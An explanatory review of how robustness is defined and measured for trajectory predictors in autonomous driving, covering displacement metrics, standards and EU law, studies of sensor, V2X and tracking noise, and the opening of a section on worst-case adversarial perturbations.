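# Definitions of robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous driving

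## What a trajectory predictor does and what a robustness claim must specify

A trajectory predictor, also called a motion forecasting model, predicts the likely paths of the road users around a self-driving vehicle over the next few seconds. It uses their recent motion and usually a map. Researchers call any road user an agent, whether it is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The vehicle needs these predictions because its own manoeuvres take time. For example, whether it can safely pull out in front of an approaching car depends on where that car will be in three seconds, as well as where it is now.

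A predictor that scores well on recorded traffic can still fail on the road. Researchers call a predictor robust if it resists such failure, but some mean that it tolerates noisy sensors, others that an attacker cannot mislead it, and others that it stays accurate in a city absent from its training data. Two papers can therefore both report a robust model after testing entirely different properties.

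### Between perception and planning

The software of a self-driving vehicle usually runs as a chain of modules. Localisation and perception modules work out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, the predictor forecasts how the surroundings will move, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, point out that most benchmarks test the predictor in isolation from this chain. They give it error-free input and score its output against recordings, which is called open-loop testing. In a working vehicle, the input contains the perception software's errors, and a more accurate forecast does not always lead to better driving.

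A trajectory predictor takes a set of tracks as input. Perception software detects objects in camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and a tracker links the detections over time into one path per agent. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the task as follows. An agent's state at one moment contains its position and sometimes its velocity, acceleration and heading. The input X contains the states of all agents over the last H time steps. A model M with learned parameters θ maps X to a forecast Ŷ = M_θ(X), which should be close to Y, the paths the agents then take.

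Wang and colleagues write the output as a probability distribution over future states instead of a single forecast. Suppose a car approaches a junction without signalling. Its last two seconds of motion are compatible with a left turn, a right turn and no turn at all, so it would be correct to give weight to all three. A single best guess can be worse than any of them, because the average of a left turn and a right turn may run straight into a traffic island. Many models therefore output a multimodal prediction, consisting of K alternative paths for one agent, usually each with a probability. However, the recording contains only the path the driver took, so the K alternatives can be scored only against that path, which is called the ground truth.

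### Scoring a forecast

The usual scores are distances. Write yₜ for the recorded position of an agent at step t, ŷₜ for the predicted one, and n for the number of steps in the forecast. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two paths, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/n) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖

For a multimodal prediction, evaluators commonly compute the error of each of the K paths and keep the smallest:

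minADE_K = min over k of ADE(k)

minFDE_K = min over k of FDE(k)

The miss rate counts the cases in which even the best endpoint falls too far away. For S test cases and a distance threshold τ,

miss rate = (number of cases with minFDE_K > τ) / S

A very simple predictor shows how the scores work. It has no learned parameters. It takes two measured positions of a car, the latest one p0 and an earlier one p_h from h seconds before, and assumes that the car will keep the speed that these two positions imply. Its forecast for T seconds ahead is

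p(T) = p0 + (p0 − p_h)T/h

The fraction (p0 − p_h)/h is the estimated speed, which the formula multiplies by time to get the distance travelled. For example, if a car travels at 10 m/s and its position is measured one second apart, at −10 m and then 0 m, the formula gives a position of 30 m three seconds after the latest measurement.

In the next case, the driver brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The table compares the recorded positions with the constant-velocity forecast and with a second forecast that assumes braking at 3 m/s².

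| Seconds ahead | Recorded position | Constant-velocity forecast | Forecast with braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m | 10 m | 8.5 m |
| 2 | 16 m | 20 m | 14 m |
| 3 | 21 m | 30 m | 16.5 m |

The constant-velocity path has errors of 1, 4 and 9 m, so its ADE is about 4.7 m and its FDE is 9 m. The braking path has errors of 0.5, 2 and 4.5 m. A model that predicted both paths would have a minADE_2 of about 2.3 m and a minFDE_2 of 4.5 m, which would still count as a miss at a 2 m threshold.

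Adding a path to the set can never raise minADE_K or minFDE_K, so the scores of two models are comparable only at the same K. Neither score uses the probabilities, so a model that gave the right path a 5 per cent chance scores the same as one that gave it 95 per cent, although a planner would treat the two forecasts very differently. The scores also measure distance rather than the consequences of an error. Hagenus and colleagues note that a large ADE does not necessarily mean a collision, and that FDE ignores the shape of the path before its endpoint. Their survey lists scores closer to driving, such as the collision rate (the share of samples in which a predicted path runs into a neighbouring agent) and the off-road rate. Few of the 17 papers on robustness that it covers used them. Nearly all reported ADE and eleven reported FDE, but only two reported the collision rate.

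### Three requirements under one name

Hagenus and colleagues define a robust predictor intuitively as one that produces consistent outputs when its input history is slightly perturbed. They distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns small, worst-case changes to the input, and testing it first requires an attack model, which is a precise statement of what the attacker may do. Natural robustness concerns changes that respect the physical limits of a real vehicle and look like normal driving. They also require resistance to overfitting, meaning that the model should learn the real relationship between past and future motion rather than patterns that hold only in its training data.

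A predictor can meet any one of these three and fail the others. A predictor that returned the same fixed point on the map whatever its input would be perfectly consistent, under attack or otherwise, but useless. The constant-velocity formula cannot overfit, because it has no parameters to fit. Yet if the tracker reports the latest position 0.1 m too far forward, the three-second forecast moves by 0.4 m, because p0 enters the calculation once as the starting point and three more times through the estimated speed. A learned model might smooth away almost all of such a shift and still go wrong in another town because it had memorised the bends of the streets in its training set.

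Adversarial and natural robustness also do not imply each other. A model may handle nearly all ordinary variation in driving and still fail badly on one narrow combination of input shifts, which random testing would seldom find but an attacker would search for. Conversely, a guarantee against every shift of up to 0.1 m does not cover the ordinary case of a driver who drifts half a metre within the lane.

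Sensor noise fits the division badly. The survey lists it among the spurious features that should not affect a prediction, but a recorded position that jitters sideways ten times a second is neither an attack nor a path a real car could drive, so it fits neither heading as the survey defines them. Attacks restricted to physically feasible paths fit both headings, and Hagenus and colleagues describe such attacks as a way to find the most realistic yet worst cases. The two headings seem to mix how a tester selects perturbations (by searching for the worst one or by taking typical ones) with which perturbations the tester allows at all, although these choices are independent.

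Researchers also mostly measure accuracy on perturbed data rather than "consistent output". Eleven of the 17 papers tested their models on perturbed data, and they mostly reported ADE and FDE, which compare the forecast with the ground truth rather than with the forecast for the clean input. The two comparisons can give different results. In the braking example, if the tracker reports the latest position 0.1 m too far back, the constant-velocity forecast drops from 30 m to 29.6 m. This change makes the output less consistent, but it reduces the error from 9 m to 8.6 m because the recorded car ended at 21 m.

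Consistency is also not always desirable. If the car really was 0.1 m further on and had been moving faster, the forecast should be different. Hagenus and colleagues similarly worry that once an attack perturbs the history enough to change its meaning, nobody can tell whether the altered forecast reveals a weakness or is a correct response.

Developers usually check for overfitting by holding back part of the data as a test set. If they draw training and test scenes at random from the same recordings, the check can detect a model that memorised individual scenes, but not one that learned patterns peculiar to the city where the recordings were made, because the test scenes share those patterns. Detecting the latter requires test scenes from a different population than the training scenes, a situation called distribution shift. Three of the surveyed papers tested on data selected for a particular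 kind of scene or place, far fewer than tested on perturbed input.

### What the word means elsewhere

Engineers used the term "robustness" long before trajectory predictors existed. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, lists a 2010 definition from the international standards bodies: the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. The newer standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, as worded by the software quality site arc42, defines robustness more broadly as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances".

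No predictor could satisfy that definition if it were taken literally. When a driver brakes hard for a reason that doesn't show in the tracks, the constant-velocity formula and every learned model will predict the wrong motion. ISO/IEC (2025) repeat the broad wording in a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing neural networks (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3), then add that it covers several related properties. The draft is open for comment and may change, but it is the most detailed of the official texts, and two of its distinctions apply well to driving.

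One distinction separates robustness inside the intended domain of use from robustness outside it. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, for which background noise is an in-domain difficulty and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one. For a trajectory predictor built for one city's roads, a rare manoeuvre on a familiar street would be in-domain, while a foreign road layout would be out-of-domain. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the draft counts data "distributed differently" as out-of-domain but discusses distribution shift under the in-domain heading.

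Stability requires that the output not change at all under a perturbation, while sensitivity allows the output to change as long as it stays within a certain neighbourhood. Sensitivity suits a trajectory predictor better, because a small real change in a car's motion should produce a small change in its forecast.

The draft also requires the organisation running the assessment to define the intended domain beforehand and, for pass-or-fail methods, to set a threshold before the test. It describes several quantities that the threshold may limit, including the drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions, the percentage of individual tests that fail, and the estimated probability that the system violates a stated property. A model could pass on one of these and fail on another, because its average drop in performance can be small even if it makes a few very large errors.

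Philosophers of science have supplied the most exact general account. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that "robust" is an incomplete description until somebody has named four things. The *target* is whatever should stay stable. The *modifier* is whatever changes. The *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is the amount by which the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

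for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here d measures the distance between the two values of the target, and do(M) = m is causal notation for setting M to the value m and letting the consequences follow. For the constant-velocity formula, M could be the measured latest position, D the shifts of up to 0.1 m either way, T the forecast for three seconds ahead, and α half a metre. The forecast then moves by at most 0.4 m, which is within α, so the formula is robust under this definition.

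The model is robust in this sense even though its prediction for the braking car is off by 9 m. Freiesleben and Grote accept this consequence. They define robustness relative to how the model behaved before the change, and think it is worth testing only if the model already performs well under its training conditions. They also distinguish robustness from ordinary generalisation, which is low error on unseen data from the *same* distribution as the training data. On their account, a robust model first needs a good score on a randomly drawn test set, but that score does not show that the model is robust.

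The target of a robustness claim can be a model's performance, its individual predictions, or the explanations that accompany them. Performance is the common choice, but *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises the reliance on task scores such as accuracy as lacking a theoretical justification. This objection has some force for trajectory predictors, because ADE is only loosely connected with safe driving.

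Freiesleben and Grote's "for all" is a strong condition, because a single bad change in the domain makes the claim false, however improbable that change is. They assign the weighing of changes by likelihood to a related concept, uncertainty quantification. The ISO/IEC draft is more permissive and accepts average drops in performance and failure rates as measures of robustness. The choice of definition makes a large practical difference, because a worst-case claim requires only a list of permitted changes, whereas an averaged claim also requires a statement of how often each one occurs.

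### The European Union's AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also uses the term, requiring high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The fifth paragraph covers attacks and places inputs designed to cause a mistake under cybersecurity, whereas ISO/IEC count resistance to such inputs as a form of robustness. A carmaker's lawyer and its machine-learning team could therefore both use the word correctly but mean different tests.

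The article does not define robustness or specify an error measure or threshold. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against performance disruptions.

Article 15 affects road vehicles mostly indirectly. The Act amends Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144, the main laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 does not apply directly to products covered by those laws. Instead, the amendments require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules for vehicles.

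The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this July, also narrows what counts as a "safety component", on which the high-risk classification of many systems depends. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and installation in a regulated product is not enough. This presumably includes a predictor that feeds emergency braking but not one that only makes cruise control smoother.

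### Five questions

Freiesleben and Grote's four terms, with the choice between averages and worst cases made explicit, give five questions that any claim of robustness has to answer:

1. Which property is kept: the forecast itself, its accuracy, or the safety of the resulting drive?
2. Against which change: noise, an attack, a deleted agent, a new city?
3. Over which range of that change?
4. Averaged over the range, or in the worst case within it?
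5. Within what tolerance?

The survey's three requirements answer them only in part.

| Question | Adversarial robustness | Natural robustness | Resistance to overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property kept | Consistent output by definition, mostly ADE or FDE in tests | The same | Accuracy |
| Change | A harmful perturbation of the history | A variation that normal driving could produce | Scenes unlike the training data |
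| Range | The limits in the attack model | Physical feasibility | The slice or dataset that the tester picks |
| Averaged or worst-case | Worst-case | Left open | Usually averaged |
| Tolerance | Left open | Left open | Left open |

A "worst-case" result can still involve averaging in several places. ADE averages over the time steps of one forecast. If a tester then searches for the worst perturbation in each scene and averages the resulting errors over a thousand scenes, the result is a mean of worst cases, which does not bound the error in any particular scene.

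Vague claims are common in this literature, and the survey contains one. Hagenus and colleagues write that adding random noise, typically Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, to every position in the training data should "enhance the robustness of the network to minor perturbations and inaccuracies". The surrounding text partly specifies the kind of error, since the added noise is positional. But "inaccuracies" could also include a wrong heading, a missing observation or an outdated map, and training on one kind of error need not help with the others. The sentence also gives no range for "minor". Five centimetres and half a metre are both minor beside a 30 m forecast, though half a metre is a good part of the gap between two cars in adjacent lanes. The sentence does not specify which property is kept or whether the benefit is an average one.

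"Enhance" describes an improvement rather than setting a tolerance. A model whose error used to double under noise and now grows by 80 per cent is more robust in that sense but may still be far from good enough for driving. A smaller percentage increase also does not imply a smaller error. If noise raises one model's error from 1 m to 1.5 m and another's from 2 m to 2.2 m, the relative degradation is 50 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second, but the second is still less accurate under noise.

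Whether the constant-velocity formula counts as robust depends on the missing answers. Suppose the car still travels at 10 m/s, the two measurements are one second apart, the forecast is for three seconds ahead, and the property to be preserved is the forecast itself. If the error in the latest position is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 m and 0.1 m, the forecast moves by 0.2 m on average and by 0.4 m at worst. With a tolerance of 0.3 m, the formula is robust on average but not in the worst case. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, it is robust in both senses. If the tolerance stays at 0.3 m but the range of the error doubles, the forecast moves by 0.4 m on average and by 0.8 m at worst, so the formula is robust in neither sense.

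With invented figures, a version of the survey's sentence that answers all five questions might be "Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to every observed position raises the model's mean minADE_6 on the test set by no more than 5 per cent." Another laboratory could repeat this test and find the claim false.

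## Noise and gaps in the tracked input

In the mildest kind of input error, road users move exactly as they did in the recording, but the vehicle measures them badly. Measured positions may jitter, and the tracker may detect a car late or lose an agent's history. A predictor is robust in this sense if its forecasts stay accurate on average despite such errors.

Write f for the predictor, X for the error-free input, Y for the ground truth, n for the measurement error and D for a score such as minADE_6. The average error under noise is

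R = E[D(f(X + n), Y)]

where E is the mean over the test scenes and over a stated distribution of n. Testers compare R with the error on clean input, E[D(f(X), Y)]. For a gap such as a missing map, they replace X + n with a damaged copy of X. Unlike a worst-case measure, R weights each error by its frequency.

Noise in the tracked input does not change the ground truth when a model is tested on recordings. If a lidar places a car 0.2 m too far forward, the driver still brakes at the same point. The recorded path therefore remains the right answer, and any extra distance between it and the prediction is a real loss of accuracy. This does not hold on the road, where a bad forecast could make the self-driving vehicle brake and the drivers behind it react.

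### How position noise grows in a forecast

The constant-velocity formula, p(T) = p0 + (p0 − p_h)T/h, shows how much a small measurement error can matter. Suppose that the two measured positions have independent errors e0 and e_h, each with mean zero and standard deviation s. The forecast is then off by

(1 + T/h)·e0 − (T/h)·e_h

The variances of independent errors add, so the forecast error has a standard deviation of

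s·√((1 + T/h)² + (T/h)²)

With s = 0.2 m and a forecast for T = 3 s, the formula gives 1.0 m if the two measurements are one second apart and about 8.6 m if they are 0.1 s apart. A car at 10 m/s covers only 1 m in 0.1 s, so errors of 0.2 m in both measurements put the estimated speed off by about 2.8 m/s, and the formula multiplies that speed error by three seconds.

A longer history makes the forecast much less sensitive to noise. If a predictor fits a straight line through five seconds of positions, measured ten times a second, the same noise gives its three-second forecast a standard deviation of only 0.11 m. However, the predictor also reacts more slowly to changes in speed. When a driver has been braking for half a second, nine tenths of the positions in the fit were recorded before the braking began.

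Noise can also have little effect on the average score. For the braking car in the earlier example, the clean forecast was 9 m too far ahead. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 m pushes that forecast forwards as often as backwards, so the mean FDE stays at 9 m. For a car that keeps a steady speed, the same noise raises the mean FDE from zero to 0.8 m. An inaccurate predictor can therefore seem robust because its errors on clean input are much larger than the noise.

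### Noisy sensors and second-hand positions

*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of robustness in five recent models: DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE. It uses Argoverse 2, a public dataset of about 250,000 driving scenes from six US cities. For each scene, a model receives five seconds of history and predicts the next six. The dataset's makers cleaned the tracks offline, so the training data contains few of the errors that a vehicle's own sensors would produce.

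The study adds two kinds of noise. One is sensing noise, which affects agents that the vehicle can see itself. It is Gaussian, and its standard deviation for position is 0.001 times the distance, or 5 cm at 50 m and 14 cm at 140 m, the limit of the simulated sensors' range. The same number applies to speed in metres per second and heading in radians. At 50 m, the heading error therefore has a standard deviation of about 3 degrees, enough to shift the end of a straight 60 m path about 3 m to one side. The reported results do not separate the effects of the position, speed and heading errors.

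The simulated vehicle relies on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment, to track hidden or distant agents. A car sending a message reports positions relative to its own, so an error in its satellite positioning shifts the reported position of every agent. Salehi and colleagues model this error as Gaussian position noise with a standard deviation of up to 2 m, and up to 5 m in a harder test.

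DeMo++ gave these results:

| Input | minADE_6 | minFDE_6 | Miss rate, six paths | minADE_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 12% | 1.50 m |
| Sensing noise only | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 16% | 1.77 m |
| Sensing noise and 0.5 m V2X noise | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 23% | 2.64 m |
| Sensing noise and 1 m V2X noise | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 28% | 3.54 m |
| Sensing noise and 2 m V2X noise | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 33% | 4.79 m |

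Noisy V2X data increased prediction error even when it made up little of a target's history. With 2 m of noise, minADE_6 rose by about 52 per cent for targets that the vehicle's own sensors covered for more than 90 per cent of their history.

Salehi and colleagues call all five models "relatively robust" to sensing noise, although it raised DeMo++'s minADE_6 by 41 per cent, its minFDE_6 by 24 per cent and its minADE_1 by 18 per cent. They seem to mean robust relative to V2X noise, which quadrupled DeMo++'s minADE_6. That comparison does not set a limit on how much a model's error can rise before it no longer counts as robust. With a limit of 20 per cent, DeMo++ would be robust to sensing noise on minADE_1 but not on minADE_6 or minFDE_6.

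The 41 per cent amounts to 0.25 m, which may not matter to a planner that keeps well over a metre from other cars. The rise in the miss rate is more worrying, because it means that in four more cases out of every hundred, none of the six paths ended within 2 m of where the agent went.

The same group reached a harsher conclusion in a shorter conference paper, *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), which tested only DeMo++ and used simulated sensors with a range of 200 m instead of 140 m. The group cited a 1.3-fold loss of accuracy under small noise and a 3.9-fold loss under the largest noise as evidence of "strong sensitivity". The mildest condition, sensing noise with 0.1 m of V2X noise, raised minFDE_6 by a factor of 1.32, compared with 1.24 for sensing noise alone in the five-model study. DeMo++ behaved much the same in both papers, and the wording probably differs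 because the group compared the small-noise result with something different in each.

The comparison between models is similarly ambiguous. Forecast-MAE had the largest errors under noise, while DeMo++ and QCNet kept minFDE_6 below 4 m even at the 2 m noise level. Salehi and colleagues conclude that models ranked lower on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard are more sensitive, and they name DeMo++ the most robust because of its low miss rate. But they base this partly on absolute errors under noise, which also reflect how accurate each model was on clean data.

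### Filtering the input or retraining the model

Developers can clean up the track before the predictor uses it, or train the predictor on noisy tracks. Salehi and colleagues tried both methods on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE. They cleaned the target's track with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts an agent's next position from a simple motion model and corrects that prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the lower estimated error. They also retrained both models, without changing their design, after adding sensing noise and V2X noise of 0.1 to 2 m to the targets' histories in the training data.

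Retraining worked much better than the filter. At the 2 m noise level, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.2 times their errors on clean input. With the filter, errors rose to about 2.5 times the clean-input level for DeMo++ and 4 times for Forecast-MAE. At 5 m, a higher noise level than any in the training data, the retrained models had a minFDE_6 of about 1.5 m for DeMo++ and 1.8 m for Forecast-MAE, compared with 3.0 m and 9.8 m with the filter.

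The comparison probably overstates the advantage of retraining somewhat. The filter assumed a position error of 0.3 m in every test, though the errors went up to 5 m, so it gave far too much weight to bad measurements. Salehi and colleagues chose its settings by trying several configurations, but no single setting can suit the whole range. The V2X noise also affected only position, so a retrained model could learn to discount the reported positions of distant agents and rely on their reported speed and heading. This would fail if those were wrong too.

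The success at 5 m shows that the models did not merely memorise one noise level, but the noise had the same Gaussian form as in training and was only larger. Retraining also changes which inputs resemble the model's training data, so it is not obvious whether the result belongs under noise tolerance or distribution shift.

### Missing maps, late detections and a wrong heading

Some input errors are larger than jitter. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023), Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues tested three they had seen while running prediction models in a real vehicle. They removed the map, kept only the latest observation of the target (as if the sensors had just detected it), or turned its latest heading by 90 degrees. The test scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with one second of history and eight seconds to predict.

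The table compares the minADE, in metres, of a constant-velocity predictor and three learned models. The LSTM, a recurrent neural network, uses only the target's own track, while MotionCNN and MultiPath++ also use the map and the surrounding agents.

| Model | Original data | No map | Latest observation only | Heading 90° off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
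| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

The constant-velocity model is completely stable here because it uses no map, history or heading, but MultiPath++ without a map was still almost four times as accurate. The late-detection test favors the constant-velocity model, which takes the current velocity directly from the dataset. The two-position formula could not make a forecast from a single observation, and a real tracker usually needs several detections to estimate a velocity.

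The heading error was so damaging because developers often rotate each scene when preparing the data so that the target faces in a fixed direction, which makes the learning task easier. If the heading is wrong, the map and every other agent are rotated incorrectly as well. With this error, all three learned models did worse than constant-velocity prediction.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues next retrained the models on a mixture of original and damaged data. MultiPath++'s error with the wrong heading fell from 20.70 to 1.31 m, as good as its result on clean data. But the heading was always wrong by exactly 90 degrees. A model may learn to recognise a car that seems to drive sideways and correct its heading, which would be little evidence that retraining helps when the heading varies by 20 degrees.

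Retraining reduced the errors caused by gaps less consistently. Without a map, it cut MultiPath++'s error from 2.30 to 1.81 m but raised its error on the original data from 1.34 to 1.56 m. With late detections, it cut MotionCNN's error from 3.96 to 1.75 m, but MultiPath++'s only from 2.49 to 2.40 m. MotionCNN reached 1.75 m from a single observation, so missing information cannot fully explain MultiPath++'s remaining error.

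In many individual scenes, the damaged input gave a *better* forecast. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned the true relationships in the data. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because any change that moves a forecast will sometimes move it closer to the recorded path by luck, as when a position error of 0.1 m improved the forecast for the braking car. Their caution about retraining is more convincing, because retraining protects against the faults that developers thought of, and nobody can list every fault in advance.

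Perception software may also miss only some of the lanes or agents. Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Modal Motion Prediction*, deleted them at random from the input of two models, PGP and DenseTNT. Removing 20 per cent of the lane segments raised DenseTNT's minADE from 0.763 to 0.858 m and nearly doubled its miss rate, from 4.3 to 8.4 per cent. Removing all the surrounding agents raised its minADE only to 0.803 m. For PGP, removing all the surrounding agents harmed predictions about as much as removing a tenth of the lanes.

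Failing to detect other cars can matter even when it barely changes the average prediction error. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues point out that in most recorded scenes the other agents have little effect on the target's path, and that the target's own history already contains much of what a model needs. If the target brakes for a car that the perception software missed in 2 per cent of scenes, and this adds 5 m to the error in each, the average rises by only 0.1 m, although those few scenes may be the dangerous ones.

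### How trackers go wrong

Most of these studies add noise with a simple statistical form. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues complain that researchers often don't justify the size of the Gaussian noise they add. A stronger objection is that independent Gaussian noise doesn't have the same structure as real tracking errors. Trackers smooth their output, so a track that is 20 cm too far left will probably still be too far left a tenth of a second later. A tracker can also assign a detection to the wrong agent, which is a different kind of error.

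The table below uses the recurring example to illustrate the first part of the objection. Its entries are the standard deviations of the forecast error three seconds ahead. The position error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m throughout. In the last column, the correlation between two position errors decays exponentially with the time between them, to about 0.37 after one second.

| How the predictor estimates speed | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
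|---|---|---|
| Two positions, 1 s apart | 1.0 m | 0.8 m |
| Two positions, 0.1 s apart | 8.6 m | 2.7 m |
| Line fitted through 5 s of positions | 0.11 m | 0.35 m |

Correlation between errors improves the two-position forecasts, because subtracting one position from the other cancels the error they share, but it makes the fitted line worse, because shared errors do not average out. A test with independent noise therefore overstates the harm from noise to a predictor that uses the last few positions and understates the harm to one that averages over a long history.

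The V2X results need particular care for this reason. If a transmitting car misjudges its own position by 2 m, the error probably changes little within five seconds. A constant shift of 2 m moves the constant-velocity forecast by 2 m, whereas independent errors of that size, one second apart, give the forecast a standard deviation of 10 m. But filtering can't average out a constant shift, and a sideways shift of 2 m could put a car in the wrong lane on the map. Salehi and colleagues specify no correlation over time, so their test could make the original models look less robust than they are and overstate the benefit of retraining.

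Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of noise in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*. For training, they added either Gaussian noise or noise from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which each error starts from the previous one, drifts back towards zero and receives a new random push. They based the size of the pushes on a tracker's measured errors. They studied pedestrians in surveillance video, so their numbers do not carry over to cars, but they tested on the output of a real tracker.

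On video from a street in Oxford, both kinds of noise helped all three models, and the correlated kind helped more. The models' minADE_20 fell as follows:

| Training data | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 0.79 m | 1.56 m | 0.91 m |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.60 m | 0.92 m | 0.70 m |
| With correlated noise | 0.58 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m |

Gaussian noise achieved between about two thirds and nine tenths of the improvement, so simple noise is still useful for training, even though the objection is right that it is unrealistic. The objection is stronger against testing with such noise, because the size of the error is then the result. Salehi and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of noise, so their experiment cannot show how well the retrained models would perform with a real tracker.

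Training on the real tracker's output did worse than training with synthetic correlated noise. For VISTA on the Oxford video, the error was 0.91 m, against 0.64 m with the synthetic noise and 0.69 m with a Kalman filter and no retraining. Da Silva Martins and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit to one tracker's error patterns. Another possible reason is that a real recording contains only one set of errors, while synthetic noise can vary each time a scene is used in training. On a second dataset, VIRAT, the filter and the synthetic noise tied for VISTA at 0.58 m, so the large advantage of retraining over filtering in the V2X study may not be general.

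Trackers can also be unsure which detection belongs to which agent. Da Silva Martins and colleagues pass this doubt on to the predictor by giving it a mean position and a measure of spread instead of a single point. The variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance of the candidate detections + variance between the candidates

If two equally likely candidates lie 3.5 m apart, about one lane width, their mean is halfway between them, where there is no agent. The second part adds a standard deviation of 1.75 m, which indicates to the predictor that this position is unreliable.

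The warning disappears once the tracker has assigned the wrong identity with high confidence, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues exclude such completed identity swaps from their method. A swap can cause a much larger prediction error than noise. Suppose two cars drive side by side at 10 m/s in lanes 3.5 m apart. If the tracker joins one car's latest position to the other's position from one second earlier, the constant-velocity formula gives a sideways speed of 3.5 m/s and places the car 10.5 m to the side after three seconds. With Gaussian noise of 0.2 m, a measurement error of 3.5 m would practically never occur.

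*HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the complete loss of identities by giving models every past detection in Argoverse 2 without the labels that link detections of the same agent. QCNet's minADE_6 rose from 0.65 to 2.00 m and its miss rate from 16 to 52 per cent. DeMo's minADE_6 rose from 0.61 to 2.09 m. After further training with hidden histories, QCNet's minADE_6 was 0.77 m.

The paper's own model, HiMAP, reached 0.68 m without any labels. It marks past detections on a separate map for each moment, then works backwards from the agent's current state to find the marks that fit the agent's earlier path. When tracking resumed after a failure, QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history to outperform HiMAP. Vehicles travelled 10.7 m on average in that time.

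Xu and colleagues present HiMAP as a fallback for when tracking fails. To use it that way, the vehicle would need to detect the failure, which is easy if the identity labels disappear but hard if two of them are swapped. Their test used the dataset's cleaned detections, so it measured the effect of losing identities without position noise or missed agents. In heavy rain or a dense crowd, all three problems would probably occur together.

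### Predicting from raw sensor data

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways to evaluate predictors under realistic perception. Researchers can add perception errors to the predictor's input, as in the noise studies above, or evaluate perception and prediction together. Adding errors shows which error made the predictions worse, but researchers have to choose which errors to add. Joint evaluation uses whatever errors the perception software makes, including combinations that researchers might not think to simulate.

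Some systems have no separate track to which a tester could add noise. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes end-to-end forecasting as a function that maps raw sensor data, such as camera images and lidar points, directly to future paths. The definition of average error still applies if X stands for the sensor data and n for, say, missing lidar points. If such a system uses no labels, they cannot be swapped, but it may still confuse two agents internally, where the mistake is harder to find.

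In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind, which detects where objects will be and then works out where each one started. They found that the usual forecasting scores are unreliable in this setting and that very simple methods could exploit their weaknesses.

Suppose, for example, that a system's forecasts are off by 0.5 m for each of nine cars and by 5 m for a half-hidden tenth. Its average error is 0.95 m. If noise in the lidar data then makes the system miss the tenth car, there is no forecast to score for that car, and the average falls to 0.5 m. By the definition at the start of this section, the noise would have made the system more accurate. Peri and colleagues therefore propose scores that measure detection and forecasting together, based on average precision, a standard detection score that penalises both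 missed objects and false alarms.

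## Worst-case error under deliberate manipulation

A noise test adds random errors to a predictor's input, but an opponent could choose the errors deliberately. A driver might weave slightly within the lane so that a self-driving car behind predicts a lane change and brakes. Someone who hacks the car's software might shift a few reported positions. A predictor is adversarially robust if its error stays small even under the most harmful change to its input.

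With d for the perturbation and the other symbols as in the formula for noise, the worst-case error in one scene is

R = max over d in S of D(f(X + d), Y)

where S is the allowed set, meaning all the perturbations that the opponent may use. Researchers usually report the mean of this maximum over many scenes. The definition says very little until somebody specifies S.

### How much the allowed set matters

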